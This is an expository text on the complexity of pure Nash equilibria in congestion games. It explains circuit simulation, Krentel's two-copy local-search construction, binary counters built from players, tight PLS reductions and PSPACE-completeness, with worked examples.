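George Christodoulou and four co-authors did without negative terms in *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*. Their delays are multiples of xᵈ for a fixed whole number d, and each gate has two resources instead of three. All three players use the first resource when they play 1 and the second when they play 0. At gate k, the first has delay μᵏ·xᵈ and the second has delay 3ᵈᐟ²·μᵏ·xᵈ, where μ is a large number that sets the scale from gate to gate. For d = 2, the gate player's costs at her own gate, in units of μᵏ, are:

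| Inputs | Cost of playing 1 | Cost of playing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| both 1 | 9 (three users) | 3 (one user) |
| one 1, one 0 | 4 (two users) | 12 (two users) |
| both 0 | 1 (one user) | 27 (three users) |

The NAND is again the lower-cost choice, by a factor of at least 3. The scale has to be much steeper than before, because even correct gates now cause delays that add to the costs of the players who feed them. For d = 2, the paper requires μ to be at least 55. With μ = 55, each correction still lowers the mover's cost by a factor of more than 2.5, and a larger μ brings the factor closer to 3. The construction works even for d = 1, where delays are proportional to the number of users. So players can evaluate a circuit without unusual delay functions, although they do need delays of very different sizes.

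Since costs never fall to zero in this version, Christodoulou and his co-authors also had to check that the input players do not switch once the gates are correct. They let each input bit feed only one NOT gate. If d = 2, an input player on 1 has a cost of 4, which would rise to 12 if she switched to 0, and an input player on 0 has a cost of 3, which would rise to 9 if she switched to 1. Every combination of inputs therefore belongs to an equilibrium.

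### What it means to simulate a circuit

Each player compares the total delays of two strategies and chooses the one with the smaller total, without knowing that there is a circuit. The designer of the game decides which strategy stands for 1 and which for 0. The designer also encodes the circuit's wiring in the players' strategies and the order of its gates in the sizes of the delays.

The players' moves produce the circuit's output. The designer fixes the labels of the states before play starts, and they are the same for all 2ⁿ combinations of n input bits. This matters because with enough freedom in labelling the states, almost any process could pass for a computation. The designer doesn't need to know the output, and her description of the game doesn't contain it. She goes through the gates one at a time and writes down three resources for each, which takes polynomial time. A circuit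 with 100 gates needs only 300 resources, and even its largest delay is short when written in binary.

The simulation is looser than one computer's simulation of another, because the players have no clock and only the final state is guaranteed to be correct. Before the players reach that state, a gate player may take a value, drop it and return to it, as G₁ does on the three-step path.

This construction also does not show that equilibria are hard to find, because anyone who knows the circuit and its inputs can compute the equilibrium in a single pass through the gates. Finding an equilibrium with a particular property can be hard, however. Christodoulou and his co-authors leave the input players free to choose, which gives one equilibrium for each combination of inputs, and ask whether the output player is on 1 in any of them. This is the same as asking whether any input makes the circuit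 output 1, which is NP-hard. Finding some equilibrium of that game is still easy, since one can pick the inputs arbitrarily and evaluate the gates. In a reduction from FLIP, the result of the evaluation would have to change the inputs, but the players near the output have the smallest delays, which are too small to make the input players move.

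## Feeding the output back: how improvement steps run a local search

A circuit made of gate players computes one answer and then stops, because its inputs are fixed. But a local search has to replace its current solution whenever it finds a better one, and then compute again from the new solution. In a game, the players at the end of the circuit therefore have to make the players at the start change their values.

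### The feedback problem

Skopalik and Vöcking first describe a simple design that does not work. It uses a circuit with as many outputs as inputs, which computes a better string from any string that is not a local optimum. Gate players implement the circuit, and additional resources push each input player towards the value of the matching output player. If the design worked, play could stop only when the inputs and outputs agreed, which would happen only at a local optimum.

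The design fails because the delays shrink toward the output. In the two-gate circuit, they were 81 at the gate next to the inputs and 9 at the output gate. Suppose the player for x₁ should copy the output player G₁, and both incur a delay L whenever their values differ. Changing x₁ can add 81 to its player's delay at the gate she feeds, so she is sure to copy the output only if L is more than 81. But G₁ incurs L too, and she can avoid it by switching to the wrong value, which adds only 9 to her delay at her own gate. The circuit would then be stuck with an output that matches the input only because it is wrong. To prevent this, L would have to be less than 9.

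Other numbers don't help, because delays cannot keep shrinking all the way around a loop.

Rosenthal's theorem leads to the same conclusion without any calculation. If players could feed the output of every circuit back into its input, they could connect a NOT gate to itself. Its player would then switch between 0 and 1 forever, but no state can recur in a congestion game.

Each new round of feedback starts by overwriting inputs, which makes gates wrong again and brings back penalties that the last round removed. For the potential to keep falling, another part of it has to drop by more than these penalties add. That drop has to be permanent, or the players could return to an earlier state. In a local search, the value of the current solution can provide this drop, because it improves every time the search moves to a new solution.

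### Two copies of the circuit

Mark Krentel found a way to do this in 1989, while proving that a local search problem about weighted logical formulas is PLS-complete. The construction starts from an instance of FLIP, which here is the problem of finding an input whose output cannot be increased by flipping a single input bit.

Krentel extends the circuit so that it computes both the value of an input x and the best neighbour of x, which is the highest-valued string that differs from x in one bit. The extended circuit still has polynomial size, since it only evaluates the original circuit on n + 1 strings and compares the results. The best neighbour is called the successor of x, even if x is a local optimum and its successor is no better.

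The construction uses two copies of this circuit, TOP and BOTTOM, each with its own inputs. TOP is active when the flip variable f is 1, and BOTTOM is active when f is 0. The active copy holds the current solution, and the inactive copy is a workspace for preparing the next one.

Each input and gate in both copies has a variable with the value 0 or 1. Together with f, this makes 2(n + s) + 1 variables for an extended circuit with n inputs and s gates. The local search flips one variable at a time, so a gate variable can temporarily have the wrong value. A flip is an improvement if it raises the total weight of the satisfied clauses. The clauses fall into four groups, listed from heaviest to lightest. The last column gives weights large enough for the small example traced below.

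| Group | What the clauses require | Weight in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Active-gate clauses | Every gate in the active copy is correct | 100 per gate |
| Value clauses | Every value output of the active copy is 1 | 20 for the high bit, 10 for the low bit |
| Copying clauses | Every input of the inactive copy equals the matching successor output of the active copy | 3 per bit |
| All-gate clauses | Every gate in both copies is correct | 1 per gate |

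A clause is a list of conditions of which at least one must hold. The rule "if TOP is active, its high value bit is 1" becomes the clause "f is 0, or the high value bit of TOP is 1". A gate with two inputs takes four clauses, because four of the eight possible combinations of input and output values are wrong and each clause excludes one of them. So a wrong gate violates exactly one clause. In the active-gate group, each clause also has a condition on f that satisfies the clause when the copy is inactive.

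Within both groups of gate clauses, gates nearer the inputs have larger weights, for the same reason as in the previous section. Each value bit weighs twice as much as the next one, so the satisfied weight in this group rises and falls with the output of the active copy, read as a binary number. (The clauses of the inactive copy are switched off, so they count as satisfied whatever its output is.)

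### One round of the search

If TOP is active, its gates are correct, and its successor has a higher value than its input, the search goes through three stages.

1. The inputs of BOTTOM change, one bit at a time, until they match the successor that TOP has computed. Each flip satisfies a copying clause. It may make gates in BOTTOM wrong, but while BOTTOM is inactive, only the lighter all-gate clauses penalise those errors.
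2. The gates of BOTTOM settle. Each flip corrects a gate. It may make gates further along in BOTTOM wrong, but they have smaller weights.
3. The flip variable changes from 1 to 0, which makes BOTTOM active. Since its value is higher, the weight of the satisfied value clauses rises. The new active gates are all correct, so no active-gate clause fails. Some copying clauses may fail, because the input of TOP is now out of date, but they weigh less than the gain in value.

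The next round is the same with TOP and BOTTOM swapped. TOP loads the successor of BOTTOM's input, its gates settle, and f flips back if the new value is higher. Every flip, including those that overwrite an old solution, raises the satisfied weight.

Krentel's construction avoids the feedback problem by giving the inactive copy very small weights. A copying clause is heavy enough to change the inactive copy's inputs but far too light to make an active gate take a wrong value. While f is fixed, the weights decrease from the active gates to the copying clauses to the inactive gates, and nothing passes from the inactive copy back to the active one. Flipping f then exchanges the weights of the two copies, which closes the loop over time without the weights ever having to decrease all the way around it at once.

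This works only if gates are sometimes allowed to be wrong. If the heavy gate clauses always applied to both copies, changing an input of BOTTOM would violate a clause whenever it made a gate wrong, and the search would get stuck with the old solution in the workspace.

*PLS-completeness of string permutations* (Scheder and Tantow, 2025) uses a version of Krentel's idea with more copies of the circuit. The problem is to rearrange a string of bits, using a given list of permutations, until no permutation on the list makes the string smaller in dictionary order. The construction has n + 1 copies of the original circuit. The main copy evaluates the current input, and each of the others evaluates the input with a different bit flipped. The gates again settle one at a time, but when copy j has a better output, a single permutation exchanges it with the main copy and flips input bit j in all the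 other copies. In a congestion game, a step changes only one player's strategy, so no step can rewrite n + 1 inputs at once. With two copies and a flip variable, the rewriting can happen one bit at a time in the background.

### Why the search cannot stop too early

The description above assumes an orderly start, but the reduction is correct only if the active input solves the FLIP instance at every local optimum of the weighted clauses, including those that no orderly search would reach. A local optimum is any assignment that no single flip improves, so it might have wrong gates or mismatched inputs.

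In any local optimum where TOP is active, all gates in TOP are correct. Otherwise, flipping the variable of the wrong gate nearest the inputs would satisfy an active-gate clause and could violate only lighter ones. TOP's successor outputs therefore give the true best neighbour of its input. BOTTOM has this neighbour as its input, because flipping any input that did not match would satisfy a copying clause and violate at most some all-gate clauses. The gates of BOTTOM are also correct, since otherwise fixing the wrong gate nearest the inputs would be an improvement.

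Both copies are now correct, TOP on a string x and BOTTOM on the best neighbour of x. If that neighbour had a higher value than x, flipping f would be an improvement. No flip is an improvement, so no neighbour of x has a higher value, and x is a local maximum of the original circuit.

If the two copies start with unrelated inputs, f may flip to a string several bits away from the current solution. This is harmless here because the search can still stop only at a local maximum. Proofs about path length need another group of heavy clauses to keep the two inputs at most one bit apart.

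### From clauses to resources

The method from the previous section turns the weighted clauses into a congestion game. Each variable is a player, each clause is a resource, and a player uses the clauses that its value fails to satisfy. A clause with k variables and weight w has delay 0 for up to k − 1 users and delay w for k users.

For instance, the clause "f is 0, or the high value bit of TOP is 1" has two players. Player F, for the flip variable, uses the clause's resource when she plays 1, and the player for the value bit uses it when she plays 0. If both use it, each incurs the delay. If either changes her value, she leaves the resource and the other no longer incurs a delay there.

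A clause with k variables contributes 0 + … + 0 + w = w to Rosenthal's potential if all k players use its resource, and 0 otherwise. Adding over all clauses gives

Φ(s) = total weight of the clauses that the assignment s leaves unsatisfied.

A player's cost is the weight of the unsatisfied clauses that contain her variable. Her switch is an improvement step exactly when it lowers the potential, that is, when flipping her variable raises the total weight of satisfied clauses. The game and the weighted formula therefore have the same transition graph, and the game's pure Nash equilibria are the formula's local optima.

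Fabrikant and colleagues used this kind of translation in their 2004 proof, but their clauses each contain three variables and are satisfied unless all three have the same value. Each clause becomes two resources, one for the players on 1 and one for the players on 0, each with a delay of 0 for up to two users and w for three. Alejandro Schäffer and Mihalis Yannakakis had already shown that finding a local optimum for such clauses is PLS-complete. Turning clauses into resources is easy compared with making the clauses carry out the search. Fabrikant and colleagues call the reduction by Schäffer and Yannakakis possibly the most complex in the literature, with one exception.

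### The two-bit instance, move by move

The circuit that copies its two inputs to its two outputs has the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 on inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The best neighbour of 00 and of 11 is 10, and the best neighbour of 01 and of 10 is 11. The first bit of the best neighbour is therefore always 1, and the second is 1 exactly when the two input bits differ.

Each copy needs only three gates if a single gate replaces the four NAND gates that test whether two bits differ. Gates V₁ and V₂ compute the value by copying the input bits, and gate Z₂ computes the second bit of the successor. The successor's first bit is constant, so it needs no player. Each copy also has two input players, X₁ and X₂, so with the player F the game has 11 players. The four groups contain 42 clauses, so the game has 42 resources.

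Play starts with TOP active and both copies correct on the input 00. The table shows the input, value and successor of each copy after each move.

| Move | TOP: input, value, successor | BOTTOM: input, value, successor | Active copy | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 00, 00, 10 | 00, 00, 10 | TOP | 33 |
| X₁ of BOTTOM to 1 | 00, 00, 10 | 10, 00, 10 | TOP | 32 |
| V₁ of BOTTOM to 1 | 00, 00, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | TOP | 31 |
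| Z₂ of BOTTOM to 1 | 00, 00, 10 | 10, 10, 11 | TOP | 30 |
| F to 0 | 00, 00, 10 | 10, 10, 11 | BOTTOM | 16 |
| X₁ of TOP to 1 | 10, 00, 10 | 10, 10, 11 | BOTTOM | 15 |
| X₂ of TOP to 1 | 11, 00, 10 | 10, 10, 11 | BOTTOM | 12 |
| V₁ of TOP to 1 | 11, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 11 | BOTTOM | 11 |
| V₂ of TOP to 1 | 11, 11, 10 | 10, 10, 11 | BOTTOM | 10 |
| F to 1 | 11, 11, 10 | 10, 10, 11 | TOP | 0 |

The active copy's input goes from 00 to 10 to 11, as in the original search, but these two steps take nine moves.

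At the start, both value bits of TOP are 0, which costs 20 + 10, and the first input bit of BOTTOM does not match the successor, which costs 3. The player V₁ of TOP has a cost of 20. She could avoid this cost by playing 1, but her gate would then be wrong and her cost would be 100 + 1. So she stays at 0, the correct value, even though the current solution's low value causes her delay. Only X₁ of BOTTOM can improve. Her move satisfies the copying clause but makes V₁ and Z₂ of BOTTOM wrong, so her cost falls from 3 to 2.

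F's first move lowers her cost from 30 to 16. The 30 comes from both value bits. The 16 consists of 10 for the low-order value bit of BOTTOM and 6 because the input of TOP, 00, differs from the new successor, 11, in both bits. The moves that follow remove the 6, and the potential never returns to 30. When the workspace is ready, the potential is 30 just before F's first move and 10 just before her second. At the end it is 0. These are the penalties for the values 0, 2 and 3, so each rise in value lowers the penalty enough to allow another round of overwriting.

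Some of the moves can happen in another order. For example, Z₂ of TOP is temporarily wrong after X₁ of TOP has moved but before X₂ has. If she switches then, she must switch back later, and play takes eleven moves instead of nine. Every order from this starting state leads to the same equilibrium. The game has exactly one other equilibrium, in which BOTTOM is active on 11 and TOP has the input 10.

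### A clock and a controller

Skopalik and Vöcking solve the feedback problem differently, by adding a clock to their game, which they compare to a processor. The game has an input player for each bit of x, gate players for several circuits, and one clock player for each output bit of the original circuit. Once play is in order, the clock players' values, read as a binary number z, only count down. Unlike the output players, the clock players have delays that differ greatly between strategies, so they can force the input players to move.

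In this version, the goal is to minimise the circuit's output. The clock counts down when a clock player switches from 1 to 0 and all lower clock players switch to 1, as when 1000 becomes 0111. A clock player may switch to 0 only together with a flip of an input bit that improves x and brings its value down to the new clock reading or below. For each clock player and each possible change to an input bit, a separate circuit tests whether the change is good enough. Another player, the controller, can select a circuit only if its answer is yes. Selecting a circuit locks it by making it extremely costly for its gate players to move, so the answer stays fixed while the inputs change. The clock player then moves through intermediate strategies that trigger the input player and the lower clock players.

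The two-bit instance has the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 in its minimisation form. Suppose x is 00 and the clock is at 11, which is 3 in binary. The high clock player can switch to 0 if flipping some input bit lowers the value to 1. Flipping the first bit does this, so the clock is then at 01 and x is 10, which has value 1. The low clock player can now switch to 0 as the second input bit flips, which leaves the clock at 00 and x at 11.

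The controller and the circuits ensure that z is never less than the value of x, which prevents the clock from running out too early. If x is not a local minimum, it has a neighbour with a lower value, which is therefore at most z − 1. Flipping to that neighbour allows the clock to drop by exactly 1, which it can always do by switching its lowest 1 to 0 and the zeros below it to 1. So the clock can stop only when x has no better neighbour. Otherwise, if z could be less than the value of x, the clock could reach 0 while x still had a high value, and the players could continue only by reaching a value of 0.

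The players might also start in disorder, with the clock too low or the wrong circuit locked. Skopalik and Vöcking give such states a very large delay M. They call a state expensive if at least one player has a delay of M or more, and show that no expensive state is an equilibrium. The controller has a reset strategy that sends the clock players back to 1 so the countdown can restart. Once players leave the expensive states, they can never return, because M is larger than the potential of any inexpensive state.

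This design is more complex than two copies and a flip variable, but players save a larger share of their cost when they move. In the two-copy example, X₁ of BOTTOM reduces her cost only from 3 to 2, so a player who ignored savings of less than half would not move. In *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria*, every improvement step is α-greedy, so such players still carry out the search.

The clock and the value clauses both offset the repeated resetting of gates and inputs with a number that moves in only one direction. In the clock design, dedicated players represent this number, while in the two-copy game it is the value of the current solution, which the value clauses weigh.

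### What the players can run

The two-copy game can run other local searches besides FLIP. The argument does not require the successor to differ from the current solution in only one bit, since the inactive inputs change one at a time however many must change. For any problem in PLS, the circuit can therefore compute the solution that Improve returns, together with its value. Strings that are not solutions get the lowest value and have the solution from Start as their successor. If a half-copied string is a better solution than the active one, F may switch to it early, and the search simply continues from there.

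Programs that are not local searches have no value that rises as they run. For example, a program that makes a light blink alternates between two states, and a congestion game cannot do this forever. However, a binary counter can be added to the program's memory, with the count used as the value. "On, step 6" and "off, step 7" are then different solutions, and the later one is better. A 100-bit counter lets the players make the light blink about 10³⁰ times, and it adds only 100 input bits to each copy and a modest number of gates.

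A program that uses b bits of memory, counting everything that affects what it does next, has at most 2ᵇ memory states. If it returned to one of them, it would repeat itself and never halt. A program that halts therefore does so in fewer than 2ᵇ steps, so a b-bit counter is long enough to run it to the end. If the program does not halt, the players carry on until the counter is full and then stop in an equilibrium.

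## Exponentially long paths and the difficulty of predicting the outcome

A game that runs a program with a 100-bit counter can keep its players moving for about 10³⁰ steps. But the same players might stop after a few moves if they took turns in a different order. Someone with a computer might also find an equilibrium, perhaps even the one the players are heading for, without following their moves. So the statement that play in congestion games is slow or hard can mean four different things:

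- Some improvement path is exponentially long.
- From some starting states, every improvement path is exponentially long.
- No polynomial-time algorithm finds an equilibrium in every congestion game.
- No polynomial-time algorithm finds, for every game and every starting state, an equilibrium that the players can reach from that state.

Both statements about path length have unconditional proofs. The proofs describe a family of games and count arrows in their transition graphs, so they would hold even if P = NP. Ganian, Hoang and colleagues make the same point about local search in general in *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima*. If even the shortest path is exponentially long, an algorithm that must follow improvement steps cannot be fast.

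Both statements about algorithms are conditional. Finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if some problem in PLS has no such algorithm. Finding a reachable equilibrium is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ PSPACE.

P ≠ PSPACE is the safer assumption. PSPACE contains NP, because a program can try every candidate solution in turn, reusing the same memory. A proof that P ≠ NP would therefore settle the statement about reachable equilibria, but it could leave open whether finding an arbitrary equilibrium is hard.

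### A counter made of players

Ackermann and colleagues proved that some improvement paths are exponentially long by building a congestion game that counts in binary. Each bit has a bit player, whose strategy is the bit's value, and a reset player, who plays 0 most of the time. The reset player switches to 1 while the bit is changing from 0 to 1, which lets all lower bits return to 0, as they must when 011 becomes 100.

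The state of a bit is a pair, with the bit player first and the reset player second. To change from 0 to 1, a bit passes through (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,0). It stays at (1,0) until a higher bit's reset player goes to 1, and then its bit player returns to 0.

A simplified version of the game needs only these two players and three resources per bit. The delays are multiples of a scale s, which is 1 for the lowest bit, 10 for the next and 100 for the one after that.

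| Resource | Who uses it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | the bit player on 0, and every higher bit's reset player on 0 | 5s if all of them are there, otherwise s |
| One | the bit player on 1, and the reset player on 1 | 2s for one user, 4s for two |
| Idle | the reset player on 0 | 3s |

A reset player on 0 thus uses her own Idle resource and the Zero resource of every lower bit. If all higher reset players are on 0, a bit at (0,0) can change as follows:

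1. The reset player has a cost of at least 3s. The One resource is empty, so she moves there and pays 2s.
2. The bit player pays 5s on Zero. She joins the reset player on One and pays 4s.
3. The reset player now also pays 4s. She returns to 0, where she pays 3s on Idle and less than s on all the lower bits' Zero resources together.

The bit player is then alone on One, with a delay of 2s. She stays there because her delay on Zero would be 5s. When a higher reset player leaves Zero, the delay there drops to s, and the bit player moves back.

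With three bits, there are six players, B₀, B₁ and B₂ for the bits and R₀, R₁ and R₂ for the resets. This is the whole count from 000 to 111:

| Moves | Counter afterwards | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 000 | 900 |
| R₀ to 1, B₀ to 1, R₀ to 0 | 001 | 897 |
| R₁ to 1, B₀ to 0, B₁ to 1, R₁ to 0 | 010 | 870 |
| R₀ to 1, B₀ to 1, R₀ to 0 | 011 | 867 |
| R₂ to 1, B₁ to 0, B₀ to 0, B₂ to 1, R₂ to 0 | 100 | 600 |
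| R₀ to 1, B₀ to 1, R₀ to 0 | 101 | 597 |
| R₁ to 1, B₀ to 0, B₁ to 1, R₁ to 0 | 110 | 570 |
| R₀ to 1, B₀ to 1, R₀ to 0 | 111 | 567 |

In the step from 001 to 010, R₁ lowers her cost from 31 to 20 by moving to 1. This takes her off the lowest bit's Zero resource, so B₀ can lower her cost from 2 to 1 by returning to 0. B₁ then lowers her cost from 50 to 40, and R₁ lowers hers from 40 to 35. The four reductions add up to 27, which is the drop in the potential.

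At each reading of the counter, the potential is 900 minus three times the counter's digits read as a decimal number. At 110, for example, the potential is 900 − 330 = 570.

With n bits, the game has 2n players and the count takes 4(2ⁿ − 1) − n moves, which is 25 for n = 3. Every move is a best response, since each player has only two strategies.

The counter of Ackermann and colleagues needs more players because each player may only exchange one resource for one or two others. They wanted to show that exchanging one resource for two is enough to make play slow. A reset player in their game therefore cannot use the Zero resources of many lower bits herself. When she returns to 0, she joins a resource that another player is using, driving that player onto two other resources. That player then drives away two more players, and so on, until the Zero resource of each lower bit has gained one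 player. When the reset player goes to 1, all these players move back.

These chains add a number of players proportional to n for each bit, so n bits take about n² players. A 100-bit counter needs about 12,000. A game with N players therefore has k bits, where k is on the order of √N, and the count takes about 2ᵏ steps. This length is still exponential under the definition in *The Complexity of Local Max-Cut* (Tscheuschner, 2012), which requires at least c to the power Nᵈ steps for inputs of size N, with constants c > 1 and d > 0.

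Haken had earlier built such a counter from threshold logic networks, whose units switch on when the weighted sum of their inputs is large enough. Anshelevich and co-authors built another in a network design game, and Ackermann and colleagues adopted its overall structure.

The three-bit game also has a much shorter path from the same starting state. B₂ can move straight to 1 without waiting for R₂. She then has the One resource to herself, and her cost falls from 500 to 200. B₁ can do the same and go from 50 to 20, and B₀ from 5 to 2. Play then ends after three moves, in the same equilibrium that the other path reaches after 25. With n bits, the short path takes n moves and the long one takes exponentially many, so this game is slow only if the players move in an unfortunate order.

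### When every path is long

Proving that every path from some state is long requires removing all such exits. This is easiest in FLIP, where the circuit can give any output to any string. A Gray code lists all n-bit strings so that neighbours on the list differ in only one bit. For two bits, the list is 00, 01, 11, 10.

Take a circuit with 2n input bits, which hold two copies of a string from the list. The search is to move the first copy to the next entry, then the second copy, then the first again, and so on. For n = 2, this gives seven strings:

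| First copy | Second copy | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 1 |
| 01 | 00 | 2 |
| 01 | 01 | 3 |
| 11 | 01 | 4 |
| 11 | 11 | 5 |
| 10 | 11 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 |

The other nine strings have output 0, and the goal is to maximise the output. On the path, the first copy is either equal to the second or one entry ahead of it. If the second copy stays the same, the first can therefore take only one other value, and the same is true with the copies swapped. So a string on the path has at most two neighbours on it, the one before and the one after.

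A search that starts at the top of the table therefore has exactly one improving flip at each step until it reaches the bottom, so no choice of flips can shorten it. With 2n input bits, the search makes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 flips, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for 200 input bits.

Tscheuschner uses another method for Local Max-Cut, the weighted graph-splitting problem. He starts with a graph that has an exponentially long sequence of moves and gives a polynomial-time rule for computing the next move in the sequence. He then adds vertices and edges that evaluate this rule and prevent the original vertices from moving before their turn in the sequence. Every improvement path in the larger graph therefore contains the entire sequence. Applied to the counter, the same idea would prevent B₂ from moving before R₂.

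### Tight reductions

An ordinary PLS reduction from FLIP to congestion games need not preserve long improvement paths, because it only has to map local optima of the game back to local optima of the FLIP instance. If the FLIP instance is easy to solve, the reduction could even solve it and output a game with a single state.

Yannakakis and Schäffer (1991), in *Simple Local Search Problems that are Hard to Solve*, introduced a stricter kind of reduction, which they called tight. It requires a set R of solutions of the new instance, which serve as checkpoints, with three properties:

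1. R contains all local optima of the new instance.
2. For every solution p of the old instance, a polynomial-time algorithm can construct a solution q in R that the pull map turns back into p.
3. Suppose an improvement path in the new instance leads from one member of R to another without meeting R in between. Then the pull map turns these two members either into the same old solution, or into two old solutions of which the second follows from the first by one improvement step.

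To see why paths cannot get shorter, let p be an old solution from which every path to a local optimum has at least L steps. By the second property, R contains a matching solution q. Any improvement path from q, followed until it stops, ends at a local optimum, which is in R by the first property.

Pulling back the members of R along this path, in order, gives a list of old solutions that starts at p and ends at a local optimum. By the third property, each entry either repeats the one before it or is one improvement step further on. The list therefore contains at least L improvement steps. Each of them took at least one step in the new instance, so the new path also has at least L steps.

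The same argument shows that the old local optimum at the end of the list is reachable from p. Anyone who can find a reachable local optimum in the new instance can therefore find one in the old instance.

Krentel's construction meets the conditions for tightness once heavily weighted clauses keep the inputs of the two copies at most one bit apart. Scheder and Tantow check this for a version with such clauses. They let R be the set of assignments that satisfy these clauses and have a correct active circuit, and show that an improvement path starting in R never leaves it. Most flips on such a path do not change the current solution, and each flip of the flip variable is one step of the original search.

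Turning the clauses into resources doesn't change the transition graph, so that part of the reduction is also tight. The Gray-code instance with 200 input bits therefore becomes a congestion game of moderate size, with a starting state from which every improvement path has at least 2.5 × 10³⁰ steps. In 2004, Fabrikant and colleagues used tightness to prove that such starting states exist in general congestion games and in network games where players have different starting points and destinations.

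Making a reduction tight can take extra work. Ganian and colleagues wanted to carry long paths over from Local Max-Cut to a search for sets of non-adjacent vertices with large total weight. The existing reduction between these problems was not tight, because the search could combine parts of separate moves, so they added vertices that force it to finish simulating one move before starting another.

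An equilibrium may be easy to find even if every improvement path from a given state is exponentially long. Symmetric road networks, in which all players travel between the same two points, can have such states, but a fast algorithm finds an equilibrium without following an improvement path.

### Predicting where play ends

An improvement path can be exponentially long and still have an outcome that is easy to predict. The Gray-code search takes 2.5 × 10³⁰ flips with 200 input bits, but its final state is known in advance, because it is the last entry of the Gray-code list, written twice. The outcome is hard to predict only if the path includes a computation that nobody knows how to shortcut.

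Papadimitriou, Schäffer and Yannakakis (1990), in *On the Complexity of Local Search*, proved that following FLIP's improvement steps to their end is PSPACE-complete. In their proof, a solution holds a machine's memory and a step counter like the one in the previous section. The counter supplies the value that keeps improving.

A machine may change many bits in one step, but FLIP allows only one flip at a time, so the circuit has to prevent the search from leaving the intended path halfway through a step. One way is to use two registers, A and B, and a switch bit that determines which is current. Each register holds the machine's memory, a check bit, and a Gray-code count of the steps so far, in that order. The check bit is correct if the memory and check bit together contain an even number of 1s.

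The circuit computes its output, which is to be maximised, as follows:

- The output is 0 if the current register has a wrong check bit. It is also 0 if A is current with an odd step count, or B with an even one.
- Otherwise, the leading digits of the output are the step count of the current register plus one.
- The remaining digits show how far the other register has been prepared. The circuit computes what the machine's next step would produce and counts how many bits of the other register agree with it, from the left up to the first disagreement. If the machine has halted or the count is full, these digits are 0.

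Take a machine that blinks a light, with one bit of memory and a two-bit step count. It starts with the light off and A current:

| Flip | A: memory, check, count | B: memory, check, count | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 00 | 0, 0, 00 | A |
| Memory of B | 0, 0, 00 | 1, 0, 00 | A |
| Check bit of B | 0, 0, 00 | 1, 1, 00 | A |
| Count of B | 0, 0, 00 | 1, 1, 01 | A |
| Switch | 0, 0, 00 | 1, 1, 01 | B |
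| Count of A | 0, 0, 10 | 1, 1, 01 | B |
| Count of A | 0, 0, 11 | 1, 1, 01 | B |
| Switch | 0, 0, 11 | 1, 1, 01 | A |

The light starts off, is on after one step, and is off again after two. At each stage, only one flip improves the output. A flip in the current register never helps, because it either makes the check bit wrong or changes the parity of the count, as every flip of a Gray code bit does. In the other register, the only helpful flip corrects the first wrong bit.

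The switch cannot flip early either. In the sixth row of the table, A's count is 10, the Gray code for 3. This is higher than B's count of 1, but A can only be current when its count is even, so flipping the switch would give output 0. The count is the last part of a register to change, so once it is higher and has the right parity, the whole register is ready.

If the machine halts, the search stops with the machine's final memory in the current register. Otherwise it stops when the count is full. As before, the count can be made long enough for any run that halts, so the final string shows whether the machine halts. Deciding this for machines with limited memory is PSPACE-complete, so predicting the end of the search is at least as hard. It is no harder, because one can simulate the search while storing only the current string.

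In Local Max-Cut, no circuit computes the value of a solution, so the graph has to run the machine. Tscheuschner does this with a counter whose lowest bit switches between 0 and 1 exponentially many times. The graph has three rows of vertices that can hold the machine's memory. In one half of the lowest bit's cycle, the first row sets the bits that have to be 1 after the machine's next step, and in the other half it clears the bits that have to be 0. The second and third rows then copy the result. Each cycle of the lowest bit thus advances the machine by one step, and the counter has enough cycles for any run that halts.

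Tight reductions carry this difficulty over to congestion games. Fabrikant and colleagues conclude that, given a game and a starting state, finding an equilibrium that the players can reach from that state is PSPACE-complete. Ackermann and colleagues prove that deciding whether some sequence of best responses leads from one given state to another is also PSPACE-complete, even if each player has only two strategies.

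We can check that a state is an equilibrium by computing each player's best response. The obvious way to check a prediction that play from a particular start can end there is to follow the whole path, which may have 10³⁰ steps. If every correct prediction had a short, easily checked proof, NP would equal PSPACE, which complexity theorists do not expect.

There may thus be no practical way to learn where play ends except to simulate it step by step. PSPACE-completeness does not prove that simulation is the fastest method. Another method might, for example, need only the square root of the number of steps and still be too slow to be useful. The theorem also concerns congestion games in general, and the outcome of some games, such as the three-bit counter, is easy to predict.

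### Are the starting states contrived?

Researchers have long studied long paths in local search, and some have objected that such paths would never occur in practice. In 1988, Johnson and colleagues described the known examples for the travelling salesman problem as "contrived and complex", and noted that the search had to keep choosing its worst option to follow these paths. The same is true of the three-bit counter, which takes 25 moves only because B₂ does not use her three-move exit.

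Players who try to choose their moves well may still fail to find a short path to a local optimum. Ganian and colleagues construct starting solutions for the local search for heavy sets of unconnected vertices, and encode in them the hard problem of picking one vertex from each of k groups so that no two share an edge. If this problem has a solution, the search can reach a local optimum in at most k steps by adding those vertices. A wrong choice leads the search into a part of the instance where every path is exponentially long. They also transfer the result to FLIP. Both results rest on an unproved assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], which implies that no algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time with an exponent independent of k.

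Even if every path from a state is long, regardless of the order of moves, players may rarely reach that state. In the Gray-code instance with 200 input bits, only about one string in 10³⁰ is on the path, so a search that starts at a random string almost always stops at once. A tight reduction shows that someone can construct a bad starting state quickly, but not that players would ever reach one by themselves.

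PLS-completeness gives a better answer to this objection because it does not depend on the starting state. Suppose a polynomial-time procedure could choose a starting state and an order of moves in every congestion game so that play always ended after polynomially many steps. Following it would find an equilibrium in polynomial time, so every problem in PLS could be solved in polynomial time. If some problems in PLS cannot be, then every such procedure fails on some games. This applies to starting with every player on the first strategy in her list, and to letting players enter one at a time and choose their best strategy on arrival. Random starting states don't help either, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of PLS in polynomial time.

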